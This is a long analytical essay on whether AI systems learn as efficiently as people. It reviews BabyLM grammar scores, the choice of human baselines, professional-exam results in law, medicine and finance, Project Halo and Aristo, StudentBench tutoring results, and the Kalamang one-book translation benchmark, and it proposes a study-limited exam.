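The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests what a model can learn from about as much language as a child hears. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in the smaller track. Early entrants could go over the same text as often as they liked. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues explain in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) that the organisers now limit entries to roughly ten passes because more computing had been producing better scores and no child hears every sentence hundreds of times. Even with this limit, a "100-million-word" model may have processed a billion words. Bazin and colleagues think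 ten passes is still generous, since a child hears most sentences once.

The main grammar test is BLiMP, which has 67,000 pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair is grammatical and the other breaks a single rule, as in "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". The model gets a point when it assigns the higher probability to the grammatical one, so random guessing scores about 50%.

The best scores that Bazin and colleagues reported in September 2026 came from GPT-BERT, which won the 2024 challenge. It scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Newer entries hadn't scored higher. The best English score on the 2026 leaderboard was 80.75% on 6 May, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026).

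The gap between the best model and humans depends on whether the humans are scored individually or as a group. Twenty paid evaluators each judged 335 pairs. Individually they were right about 90% of the time, and their combined judgements were right 96% of the time. The best model was right 86% of the time.

The average also hides some serious failures. To turn "the boy who is tall is happy" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A learner that moved the first one would produce "is the boy who tall is happy?" Linguists have long argued from examples like this that children must be born with constraints on grammar, because sentences that would teach them the right rule are rare. Small models trained on about as much language as a child receives hardly beat guessing on question formation, and Bazin and colleagues found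 no improvement when the training text grew from 10 million words to 50 million.

Wilcox and colleagues are more positive about the first challenge. They say it showed that models can learn robust generalisations from about as much language as a person encounters, with the best models scoring only a few points below people on grammatical judgements. The scores fit both assessments, because models trained on about as many words as a child encounters learn most of the common grammar but not the rarer constructions that made children's learning seem remarkable.

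Training on trillions of extra words doesn't seem to improve BLiMP scores much. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the small models in the 2025 challenge did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. But the small models barely beat guessing on a test of basic world knowledge, and in one study of conversational conventions, models trained on 100 million words fell well short of children.

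The models also lacked robust in-context learning. Charpentier and colleagues looked into replacing some of the evaluation's extra training with simple prompts, but concluded that this wouldn't work for models trained on so little data. They cite earlier research in which the internal mechanism behind in-context learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, roughly 20 to 40 times the number of words a child hears by adolescence.

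Large-scale pretraining complicates all three ways of counting because it gives a model facts and also the ability to learn from new material, which is what a human-learning yardstick is supposed to measure. Counting all of pretraining as practice penalises the model for acquiring that ability.

Making the data more childlike hasn't closed the gap. Bazin and colleagues found that models trained on 4.3 million words of transcribed conversations with children got the same BLiMP scores as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. A child would presumably learn language much less well from an encyclopedia than from conversation. Entrants who added pictures failed to beat the organisers' baselines, and those who added a teacher model did no better than those who used text alone. Bazin and colleagues conclude that children and language models learn in different ways, which seems right, though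 it doesn't explain how children learn.

### Skills too recent for evolution

Sutskever thinks evolution can explain only part of the human advantage. Our ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so a person who quickly learns to drive may be relying on much built-in knowledge. Mathematics and programming are far too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them, yet people learn them reliably and from much less data than a model needs. He takes this as a sign that people "might just have better machine learning, period."

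Sutskever at first included language too, then focused on mathematics and coding. That was sensible, because language is old enough for natural selection to have shaped human aptitude for it. Patel had objected that models were already better than the average person at all three, but Sutskever was comparing how well people and models learn them, and he thought people were clearly better at that.

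A new skill can be built from old abilities. Writing is only about five thousand years old, and readers recognise letters with parts of the visual system that evolved to recognise objects. Neuroscientists call this neuronal recycling. Programming could similarly draw on language, planning and a sense of cause and effect.

Some abilities that mathematics draws on appear very early in life. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026) cites an experiment in which seven-month-old infants who had heard syllables in the pattern ABA could tell it apart from ABB, even when every syllable was new to them. Algebra requires more than recognising a pattern regardless of its items, but it would be much harder without that ability.

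Learning speeds also give the reply some support. Driving takes tens of hours to learn, while school mathematics takes well over a thousand, spread across a decade, and many adults still can't solve an equation. If people had a superb general method of learning and built-in knowledge hardly mattered, the difference might be smaller. This is weak evidence, because mathematics may simply be harder than driving.

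Sutskever's argument still makes a specialised instinct for programming very unlikely. He cautiously said that whatever makes people good at learning is "probably not so much a complicated prior". But a general method of learning would also have come from evolution. His argument therefore concerns what evolution supplied and doesn't establish how much of the human advantage evolution accounts for.

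The distinction matters to engineers because a simple principle would be easier to copy than a large stock of instincts. Brasoveanu and colleagues tried building one into small language models by adding a separate channel for the relations between words, alongside the usual one for the words themselves. After training on 10 million words, these models beat comparable standard models on BLiMP, with the largest gains on sentence structure. Making the channel bigger brought no further improvement. A small built-in bias can evidently replace some of the data needed to learn grammar, but nobody has shown that such a bias explains how people learn mathematics.

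### Which people, and under what conditions

After deciding what to count, a tester still has to choose which people to test. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) complain in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that AI researchers often use whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or online workers. They cite a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues that found small convenience samples, different test questions for people and models, and no reporting of uncertainty.

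The choice of human participants can reverse a comparison between people and a model. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), participants decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. Native English speakers recruited online got 69.0% right, or 68.5% if they had described themselves as experts in English. A group of local students who were not native speakers but had expertise in English got 80.8%. A model that scored 75% would be better or worse than people depending on which group the researchers had hired. The self-described experts did no better than the other online participants, probably because the recruitment platform never made clear that expertise meant linguistics.

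The same problem affects comparisons across benchmarks, where a single "human" line on a chart can represent quite different groups of people. *VISTA* (2026) lists the human references for several visual tests. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, used 486 members of the public. GameWorld used two computer science graduate students, and the novice of the pair became the reference for first-time play. Baby Vision, a visual puzzle test, used 16 adults with university degrees.

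*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal, recommends testing AI systems against a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. People and systems would get the same instructions and tools, and the result would be the percentage of people that the system outperforms. This design works well for broad abilities but poorly for the bar exam, because nearly everyone in the sample would fail it.

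Romero and colleagues want to go further by using the whole world as the reference. Their scale is logarithmic. With a base of 10, a question that one person in a hundred could answer is at level 2, and one that one person in a thousand could answer is at level 3. Since nobody has tested the whole world, they give a language model the results and demographics of people who took a test and ask it to estimate how everyone else would do. The best versions made small errors when predicting a full sample's results from those of its subgroups. However, that check covers only populations already tested, and it is awkward to have a language model estimate the human standard for judging language models.

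Expert baselines need to be specified just as carefully. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, has one of the more careful ones. The organisers hired 24 researchers with directly relevant experience and paid each to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The researchers had the same time limit, computing budget and AI coding assistant as the systems under test, but couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. At least two people attempted each task and only the best attempt counted, so "expert level" means the best result from two or more specialists after paid preparation. This is a higher bar than a single attempt by a typical specialist who hasn't prepared.

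Rules about tools vary widely. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a baseline of 420 people, paid £15 an hour, who could search the internet and consult AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI exclusively. This is a reasonable way to measure how people work now, but it doesn't measure people alone. Banning AI tools might not help much with online participants. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) quotes earlier estimates that between 5% and 35% of online survey respondents use language models. At the upper end of that range, AI would have contributed to the results of about a third of the participants in a supposedly human baseline.

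Readers can allow for such choices if the authors disclose them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and how their test differed from the model's. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that three major model reports from spring 2025, before the standard came out, gave many of the recommended details inconsistently and omitted a few entirely.

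These baselines mostly measure what people can already do. A human-learning yardstick also needs people who start without the skill, get the same study allowance as the machine, and take a test before and after studying. TasteVal's reading period is a step in that direction, but its participants were already specialists. Cost is probably one reason why baselines that train novices are rare. Paying twenty novices £15 an hour to study for 300 hours each would cost £90,000, before the final test.

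## Passing professional exams after limited study

The CFA Institute tells candidates to expect roughly 300 hours of study for each of the three exams that lead to the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) qualification for investment professionals. Companies that coach American law graduates for the bar exam usually recommend about 400 hours over about ten weeks. Professional exams therefore come close to being ready-made yardsticks for human learning. They test a defined skill and have a pass mark, tens of thousands of people take them, and coaches know roughly how much study those people need. Researchers who give the same exams to a machine almost always drop the limit on study and keep everything else.

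### What a pass shows

Anyone who hires a newly licensed lawyer relies on an inference that people rarely spell out:

1. The exam's questions are a sample from a larger body of knowledge and skill.
2. People can pass only by acquiring much of that body.
3. This candidate passed.
4. So this candidate has much of it.

The conclusion no longer follows if the candidate is a machine, because the second premise is only about people. The argument would need the stronger premise that anything able to pass must have acquired many of the same skills.

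Contamination is the simplest way for the stronger premise to fail. Suppose a subject has 10,000 possible questions and the exam picks 200 at random. A candidate who gets 160 right probably knows about 80% of the subject, give or take 6 points. A machine that memorised those 200 questions and nothing else would score 100% while knowing 2% of the subject. With new questions, the sampling argument works as well for machines as for people.

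New questions don't help measure abilities that the exam never tests. In *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, Davis points out that test designers leave out abilities they can assume every candidate has, such as basic common sense. They also give no credit for answering "I don't know", though a lawyer or doctor has to recognise when to look something up. He describes programs that could answer a real question from a New York science exam, about what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts, but might not be able to say whether a watermelon can be folded. Examiners would never ask the second question, because every pupil would get it right.

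Davis also warns that examiners calibrate difficulty for people, so a program that answers the hard questions may still fail easy ones. Changes that people wouldn't notice can cause programs to make mistakes, and a stray blank space once made GPT-3 fail a question it would otherwise have answered correctly. Programs also make occasional bizarre errors, which an exam is too short to reveal. A system that made a disastrous mistake once in every 5,000 answers would have about a 96% chance of completing a 200-question exam without one.

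Test questions sometimes contain clues to their answers. Davis describes a set of sentence pairs in which a program had to judge whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Programs did well, but researchers found that the second sentence alone was often enough to get the answer. The paid writers had often created contradictions by adding a negation, and the programs had learned to treat negation as a sign of contradiction.

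Davis argues that testers have to check a machine for the abilities that examiners take for granted, for instance by including questions that look too easy and asking the same thing in several forms. His examples come from GPT-3 and earlier systems, and current models have no trouble with the one about the watermelon, but his argument doesn't depend on any particular failure.

A human-learning yardstick also has to limit study, and a pass on its own says nothing about how much study the machine needed.

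### Seventy pages of chemistry

Project Halo did control the material studied. Vulcan, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's company, started it in 2002 as a first step towards a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer new questions across the sciences. The project took up the same problem as Reddy's textbook challenge. Three teams, led by SRI International, Cycorp and Ontoprise, each built a system to take an exam on 70 pages of an introductory chemistry textbook, which covered part of the syllabus for Advanced Placement (AP) chemistry, a course that lets American high-school students earn college credit.

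The teams received the pages, 50 sample questions and four months to work. They wrote the chemistry as rules in formal logic, from which a program could derive answers. Vulcan then locked the finished systems on its servers before releasing an exam of 100 new questions. The systems couldn't read English, so the teams had two weeks to translate the questions into logic, and a committee checked that no translation added or removed information. Three chemistry professors graded the answers and the explanations.

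Most of the correctness grades were above 40%. The organisers equated this with a 3 on the AP scale of 1 to 5, slightly above the human average of 2.82. The comparison is loose, because human candidates prepare for the whole syllabus, and Vulcan had chosen pages that didn't depend on understanding diagrams. Still, the systems did better than Vulcan had expected.

It is less clear whether the systems or the people who built them did the learning. At SRI, four chemists condensed the 70 pages into a 35-page summary, which engineers turned into about 150 laws and 65 terms. Ontoprise's engineers learned the chemistry themselves. SRI and Cycorp also started with large stores of general knowledge that they had built up over years. The project limited study, but people did most of the studying. Semantic MediaWiki's *Project Halo* puts the cost of that work at $10,000 per page.

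All three systems failed a question about the difference between the 3 in HNO₃ and a 3 written in front of it. The first counts atoms within a molecule and the second counts molecules, which chemistry students learn early. The systems contained the relevant facts but had no method for comparing two things and stating the difference. Davis's warning about difficulty applies here, because the same systems could calculate the acidity of a solution.

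In the next phase, scientists replaced the engineers. Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues (2010) explain in *Project Halo Update* that an expert in physics, chemistry or biology trained for about 20 hours and then entered the knowledge from roughly 60 pages of a textbook. The team avoided automatic reading because they didn't expect any such method to capture the material accurately enough.

Halo's scores nevertheless have an advantage over almost every later exam result. The builders could list all the knowledge in their systems, so they could trace a correct answer to a new question back to particular rules and say which of those rules came from the 70 pages.

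### Aristo and the unlimited textbook

Aristo, the Allen Institute for AI's science-exam system, learned from text itself, but with no limit on how much it read. In *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams*, Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019) report a score of 91.6% on eighth-grade questions, up from about 73% a year earlier. The improvement came from two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. RoBERTa's developers had pretrained it on 160 gigabytes of text, the equivalent of tens of thousands of textbooks. The Aristo team then trained the models further on reading-comprehension exams and several thousand science questions. Aristo also took the exam open-book, searching a collection of texts for sentences that might help.

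The score covers only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, which make up about a quarter of the eighth-grade exam. The team checked these questions for some of the problems that Davis raises. When they retrained a model to see only the answer options, it got 38% right across all their science questions, compared with 25% for guessing, so the options gave away only a little. When they added four wrong answers to each question, chosen to fool the system, scores fell by about 10%. They also tested Aristo on exams from 2017 to 2019, which were not in their question sets, and it scored 93.3% on the eighth-grade papers. This shows that it hadn't simply memorised the team's own questions, though copies of the exams could still have been in the pretraining text.

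Aristo's mistakes show how much it relied on finding the right passage. The team examined 30 wrong answers. In 17, Aristo had found no text supporting the correct option, and in only four had it found good support and still chosen wrongly. Aristo therefore shows that a machine can answer school science questions from a vast library of text.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam with a score of 298 out of 400, in the top 10% of candidates. Many US states use this exam. Half the marks are for multiple-choice questions and half for written work.

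Martínez (2024), in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, accepted that total for the sake of argument and asked where it would place the model among human candidates. The exam's organisers don't publish percentiles. The 90th-percentile figure seems to have come from a chart for the February sitting in Illinois, where most candidates had already failed in July. Against other groups the same score looks quite different:

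| Comparison group | GPT-4 overall | GPT-4 on written work |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates, mostly retaking the exam | about 90th percentile | not estimated |
| July candidates | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

The lower two rows are estimates that assume scores follow a bell curve and that first-time candidates' scores vary as much as those of July candidates in general. Martínez also reproduced the multiple-choice score but doubted the grading of the written work. GPT-4 still passed, but compared with the typical new lawyer it scored about the same overall and far lower in writing.

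Nobody controlled GPT-4's preparation for the exam. Martínez adds that a human candidate takes the exam from memory, while a model that has absorbed a huge amount of text in effect takes it with the books open. This describes the advantage fairly, although a person who had memorised the same books would be following the rules.

The human scores used for comparison also change. The mean scaled score on the multiple-choice part of the bar exam fell from 142.4 in July 2025 to 140.7 in July 2026, according to NCBE (2026), the body that writes the exam. Ten jurisdictions had already switched to a new exam by then. Anyone who defines general AI by reference to "the bar exam" will soon need to specify which exam they mean.

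### Law, medicine and finance since 2025

Current models do much better than GPT-4 on multiple-choice law questions. In March 2026 the legal software company Descrybe tested ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on the official 200-question bar practice exam, without web access. Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (2026) reports that each missed between 13 and 23 questions, scoring roughly 88% to 94%. The company was promoting its own system, which got all 200 right. The most useful finding is that 49 of the three models' 52 wrong answers gave no hint of uncertainty. An exam that only counts right answers can't detect this fault.

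GPT-5.5 scored 96.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 95.8% on the All India Bar Examination, according to *LeXi AI, an Indian legal AI, topped AIBE* (India PR Distribution, July 2026), another vendor's announcement. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, April 2026) documented a model that made no errors on the American law school admission test, which tests reading and reasoning rather than law. When Ku removed the reasoning that models write out before they answer, the accuracy of the best models fell by up to 8 percentage points, mostly on logical reasoning. This drop suggests that the models were working out at least some answers instead of recalling them.

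Contamination is a concern for these three tests because their publishers release the papers. The Bar Council of India also publishes its answer key. Law professors at the University of Maryland avoided the problem by giving models their own new final exams and grading the answers on the same curve as their students'. Blair-Stanek, Gifford and colleagues (2025), in *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s*, report that OpenAI's o3 earned three A+s in spring 2025 and nothing below a B. Three semesters earlier, GPT-4-turbo's grades had ranged from B+ to D. A year after the o3 results, Blair-Stanek and Tobin (2026), in *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?*, repeated the test with GPT-5.5. According to ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?*, it did no better than o3 and perhaps slightly worse. There were only a handful of exams each year, so a small change could easily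 be due to chance. The A+s are still strong evidence that o3 could apply the law to facts it had not seen before.

Results vary more on written exams from places that probably feature less in the training data. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) mixed essays by eight models with essays by 42 students of the Thai bar exam, and examiners graded them without knowing which were which. The models averaged 13.12 out of 30 and the students 12.04. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 20, one point below the best student, but five of the eight models scored at or below the student median. The models did best on the more mechanical questions.

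AI models now score close to the maximum on medical tests. In a study covered by TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97.4%, GPT-5.2 94.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 90.2% on 500 questions from MedQA, a public collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Because MedQA is public, these scores could reflect familiarity with the questions as well as medical knowledge. By September 2026, Darwin, a model from the medical AI company OpenEvidence, had answered all 660 questions in another test correctly. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* gives scores of 99.7% for Claude Fable 5 and 99.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same test.

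The finance results show how quickly the change came. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, gave old and new models the same 980 questions from mock exams. These are their scores when the models received no special instructions to reason step by step:

| Model | Level I | Level II | Level III, multiple choice | Level III, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 58.9% | 43.8% | 54.5% | 44.4% |
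| GPT-4 | 73.3% | 55.7% | 59.8% | 57.8% |
| GPT-5 | 96.1% | 94.3% | 73.5% | 71.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 97.6% | 93.2% | 81.8% | 86.6% |

The pass marks, which the researchers took from earlier studies, were 70% overall for Level I, 60% for Level II and an average of 63% for Level III. They used practice material from 2024 and 2025, partly to reduce contamination. Another AI model graded the written answers, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have favoured longer ones. Ethics remained the weakest subject, and the top models got around a fifth of the Level II ethics questions wrong.

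Candidates who pass all three levels also need a bachelor's degree and three years of professional experience to earn the charter, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (2025). The institute evidently doesn't regard the exams alone as sufficient evidence of competence, even for people.

None of these tests in law, medicine or finance controlled how much a model had studied the subject before the exam. Descrybe's ban on web access limited what a model could look up during the exam, but not what was in its training data. The Maryland professors made sure the questions were new, but o3's training had already covered contract law. The testers had little choice, because they were using finished commercial models and couldn't remove the law, medicine or accounting those models already contained.

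### What an hour of tutoring does for a person

Exam scores for people usually have the same gap, because examiners don't record what candidates knew before they began to study. A large experiment from summer 2026 did record it. Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026), in *StudentBench*, analysed results from 2,383 students, most of them aged 18 to 23, who took a practice version of the GRE, the American admission test for graduate school. Each session had three parts:

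1. The student answered 27 questions, in either mathematics or verbal reasoning, and spent about five minutes reviewing the mistakes.
2. The student then had an hour with a human tutor, an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, or an hour of videos unrelated to the GRE.
3. The student answered 27 different questions on the same topics.

Former GRE exam writers created all new questions, because old ones might have been in the AI tutors' training data. The researchers varied which of the two question sets students took first, so that an easier second test wouldn't be mistaken for learning.

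Students with AI tutors improved by about 6 percentage points more than those who watched the videos, or between one and a half and two extra correct answers out of 27. Students with human tutors improved about as much, with a difference of 0.58 points between the two tutored groups. The researchers had decided to call the two kinds of tutor equivalent if the difference was clearly less than about 4 points, which is a generous margin when the whole benefit is only about 6.

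The experiment was designed to compare teachers, but it also gives a rare measurement of how much people learn in a fixed time. It is limited as a human baseline because no group spent the hour practising alone, so the gain can't be divided between tutoring and practice, and because the second test came straight after the hour. The rate also can't continue for long, since at 6 points an hour a student would go from zero to full marks in about 16 hours, which real candidates can't do.

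A current model would be hard to put through the same procedure as a student. Northcutt and colleagues excluded anyone who got more than 24 of the first 27 questions right, since such students had almost no room to improve. A leading model would probably be excluded too because, like the well-read system in the earlier worked example, it would have a high mark and hardly anything left to learn.

### Models that do well outside exams

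Defenders of the exam results can reply that the worry about the second premise is out of date, because models now perform well at tasks much closer to professional work. In October 2026 Microsoft AI published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests, as a doctor would, instead of choosing from a list. The system was right on 83% of very hard cases, while the physicians, who could use reference materials, were right on 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

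*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, 2026) reports similar evidence from law. Sixteen American professors wrote 40 questions of the kind that students ask in contracts courses, then compared answers from models and from each other without knowing who had written them. The models' answers won about 75% of the comparisons.

In an earlier medical study that seemed to show the opposite, researchers presented cases to 21 models in stages and asked for a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that might explain the early signs. HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026) reports that every model failed on more than 80% of these questions, but all failed on fewer than 40% when they had the complete information and only needed to give a final diagnosis. Some of the models were already old when the study appeared in April 2026. MAI-DxO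 also had to start with incomplete information and choose what to find out next, so the April result is no longer good evidence that AI systems can't handle the open-ended start of a case. However, the two studies scored different things, and a system can reach the right diagnosis without producing a good list at the beginning.

The reply largely rebuts the suspicion that models have learned only how to pass exams. In medicine at least, a system that passes exams can also do some of what the exams are supposed to predict. But the reply doesn't support the claim about learning, because MAI-DxO's study was no more limited than GPT-4's.

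### An exam that limits study

MIRI suggested a vocational exam for each job, which would cover much more of the skill than a written exam. Its example was the American commercial driver's licence, which requires both a theory test and a road test. MIRI also expected a true AGI to train itself for every job on the list much faster than a person could, because of its better memory and faster thinking. But, like the employment test, the proposal would let a developer prepare the machine separately for each job, so it wouldn't measure how quickly the machine could learn a new one.

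An exam could test this if it borrowed the sealed questions of Halo, the before-and-after tests of StudentBench and the blind grading of the Thai study. One version might work as follows:

1. Lawyers write a commercial code for an imaginary country, about 150 pages long, with a set of decided cases. Some of its rules deliberately contradict those of real legal systems, so that a model can't guess them from what it has read.
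2. The people and the model answer questions on the code before seeing it. Examiners discard any question that most of them get right.
3. Everyone studies the same code and the same 200 practice questions with marked answers. The people get 40 hours. The model gets a fixed budget for computing and no access to the web, and the tester states whether its weights may change.
4. Everyone takes an exam that the examiners kept secret, including essays and some questions that look too easy. The graders don't know which scripts are the model's.
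5. A month later everyone takes a different exam on the same code without studying again, which tests whether the learning lasted.

The tester also has to decide whether the exam is open-book. People should be allowed to keep their copies of the code if it stays in the model's input during the exam. If they have to work from memory, the tester should remove the code from the model's input, leaving it only what it has stored in its weights or notes.

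Forty hours is much less than a candidate spends studying for the bar exam, but it makes the human baseline affordable. Paying twenty people £15 an hour for the study period would cost £12,000.

The choice of people to compare the model with matters more than the price. A model trained on thousands of law books would start with a large advantage over twenty novices, because it has already learned what a contract is and how lawyers argue from cases. Law graduates would be a fairer comparison for judging how quickly it learns a new code. Comparing it with novices as well would show how much of its speed comes from its earlier training in law.

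## Learning a human language from one grammar book

A real language with almost no written record can serve the same purpose as an invented legal code, which is new to every model because nobody has published it. Fewer than 200 people in Indonesian Papua speak Kalamang, and the linguist Eline Visser published its first grammar in 2022. In 2023, she, Garrett Tanzer and other researchers built Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB), a benchmark in which a model has to learn Kalamang from study materials placed in its input. The materials are Visser's grammar, a bilingual word list and, as *Cartridges* (2025) describes, 375 Kalamang sentences with English translations. The model then translates new sentences from Kalamang to English and from English to Kalamang.

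NLP News' *True Zero-shot MT* gives some reasons for choosing Kalamang: it uses the Latin alphabet, its speakers agreed to the use of their data, and it isn't closely related to any language with many speakers. The last reason matters because a learner can guess much of a language that resembles one it knows. Most English speakers could get the gist of "Tote le esseres human nasce libere", which is in Interlingua, an invented language with mostly Romance vocabulary. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 21 invented languages. When translating into English, open-weight models averaged 35.2 points on languages with borrowed vocabulary and 14.5 on languages whose creators had made up the words.

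Kalamang may no longer be completely new to models. *MiniMax-01* (2025), the Chinese company MiniMax's report on its own model, suggests that rival models had probably trained on Kalamang data, since they scored higher than MiniMax's model without any study materials. MiniMax had an interest in this explanation, but it is plausible because anyone can download the grammar. Testers can check what a model already knows by giving it the test before it studies, a baseline that the bar exam results lacked. In *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book*, Shaw, Mee and colleagues (2025) did this with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which scored 17.4 out of 100 on translation into Kalamang without the materials and 58.2 with them.

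### How the scoring works

These scores are in chrF, which compares the letters in a translation with those in a reference translation. The program cuts both into overlapping sequences of one to six characters and counts the matches:

$$F=\frac{5PR}{4P+R}$$

$P$ is the share of the translation's sequences that also occur in the reference, and $R$ is the share of the reference's sequences that also occur in the translation. The formula gives more weight to $R$, so leaving something out lowers the score more than adding something. A variant, chrF++, also counts single words and word pairs, which makes it more sensitive to word order. Scores from chrF and chrF++ aren't comparable.

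Neither measure accounts for meaning. Suppose the reference translation is "the dog ate the fish". If we count only three-letter sequences and ignore spaces, "the dog ate the dish" scores 79%, while "a hound devoured the fish" scores 33%. A score of 17 also doesn't mean the model knows 17% of the language, because wrong words share letters with the right ones.

### The human learner

Tanzer provided the human baseline himself. According to NLP News, he learned Kalamang from scratch by reading the grammar for more than ten hours, then translated the test sentences over several weeks, using the sentence pairs and the internet for reference. He scored 57.0 chrF translating into Kalamang.

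The best model result in 2023 was 45.8. Early models couldn't fit the whole book in their input, so the researchers had to give them parts of it. In 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in about a million tokens at once, scored 59.1. Shaw and colleagues repeated that test and got 59.0, and GPT-4.1 scored 58.2.

*Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026) describes the Gemini result as falling short of the human, which doesn't fit these figures. GPT-4.1's score had a standard deviation of 3 points, so a two-point lead for either side is close to a tie. GPT-4.1 is well over a year old, and although researchers still use MTOB, recent work such as *SIEVE* (2026) uses it to compare training methods. The finding that models are about level with one person therefore dates from 2024 and 2025, and current models may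 well do better.

In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024), Aycock, Stap and colleagues criticise both the test and the human baseline. The test had only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction. Tanzer could also learn from the test itself, since puzzling out one sentence might help with the next, but a model given each sentence separately can't do this. In the Gemini evaluation, a human judge who wasn't fluent in Kalamang rated the models' translations alongside his own.

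Another weakness of the comparison is that it depends on one person. Tanzer was a researcher who chose to spend weeks on an obscure language, so his score is weak evidence of how well a typical adult would do. Still, MTOB is far clearer than the professional exam results about what study was allowed. Tanzer and the model had nearly the same materials, apart from his internet access, and both started with almost no knowledge of Kalamang.

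### Examples or explanations

A grammar book explains a language's rules and illustrates them with translated sentences. Linguists usually add a word-by-word gloss to each example. One Kalamang sentence in the book means "The dog ate the fish, after he ate." It begins with *bal*, "dog", and later includes *sorat*, which the gloss splits into *sor*, "fish", and *-at*, an ending that marks the object.

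Aycock and colleagues wanted to know which kind of material the models were learning from. They used the book's formatting to pull out the example sentences and translated words, which left the explanations. They then gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model than Pro, different parts of the book and tested it on all 100 sentences in both directions. The scores are in chrF++:

| Material in the input | Length in words | Into Kalamang | Into English |
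|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | about 81,000 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | about 18,000 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | about 99,000 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples make up less than a fifth of the book, but using them alone worked as well as using the whole book for translation into English. For translation into Kalamang, using the whole book scored 3.6 points higher. That difference fell to 0.7 points when the researchers laid out the examples more cleanly, with their glosses.

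The explanations alone still doubled the score compared with no material. Aycock and colleagues attribute this gain to the Kalamang words that the explanations contain. Across their prompts, the score rose roughly in line with the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt. Once they allowed for that share, the explanations gave no significant advantage.

They also trained a small translation program on only the book's sentence pairs, without its explanations or glosses. Training took about an hour on one graphics processor. The program scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost exactly the same as Gemini with the whole book, but did worse than Gemini when translating into English.

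The evidence that translation depended mainly on examples is strong, but glossed examples also explain some grammar, such as by labeling *-at* as an object marker. Gemini scored 26.6 when translating into Kalamang with plain sentence pairs and 33.7 with glossed ones. Glosses also translate each word, so some of that gain may again come from vocabulary.

### Can models use rules at all?

Gemini 1.5 Flash might have ignored the explanations because it couldn't use them, or because the examples were easier to use. Petty and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5, on rules without examples. They generated pairs of artificial languages, with each pair defined by a list of paired rules. For English and Japanese, one such rule would put the verb before its object in English and after it in Japanese, so that "open the box" becomes *hako wo akemasu*. GPT-5 received the rules and a sentence to translate.

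GPT-5 was almost always exactly right with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars approached several thousand rules and words, about the size needed to model a human language. Changing the word order made little difference. The most common mistakes were choosing the wrong word from the vocabulary, leaving a word untranslated or omitting one. This suggests that GPT-5 could apply grammatical rules but had trouble keeping track of many of them.

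GPT-5's results show that models can learn from rules as well as examples. However, the rules it was given were much tidier than those in a real grammar book, and every word in one language matched a particular word in the other. Visser wrote her book to describe Kalamang for linguists, and it contains exceptions, ambiguous cases and theoretical discussion.

Training can also improve a model's use of study materials. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) gave small models dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar passages for 11 languages or dialects, and rewarded them for translations with high chrF scores. They then tested the models on Kalamang, which they had left out of training. One model, Qwen3-4B, raised its score for translating into Kalamang from 25.6 to 34.6.

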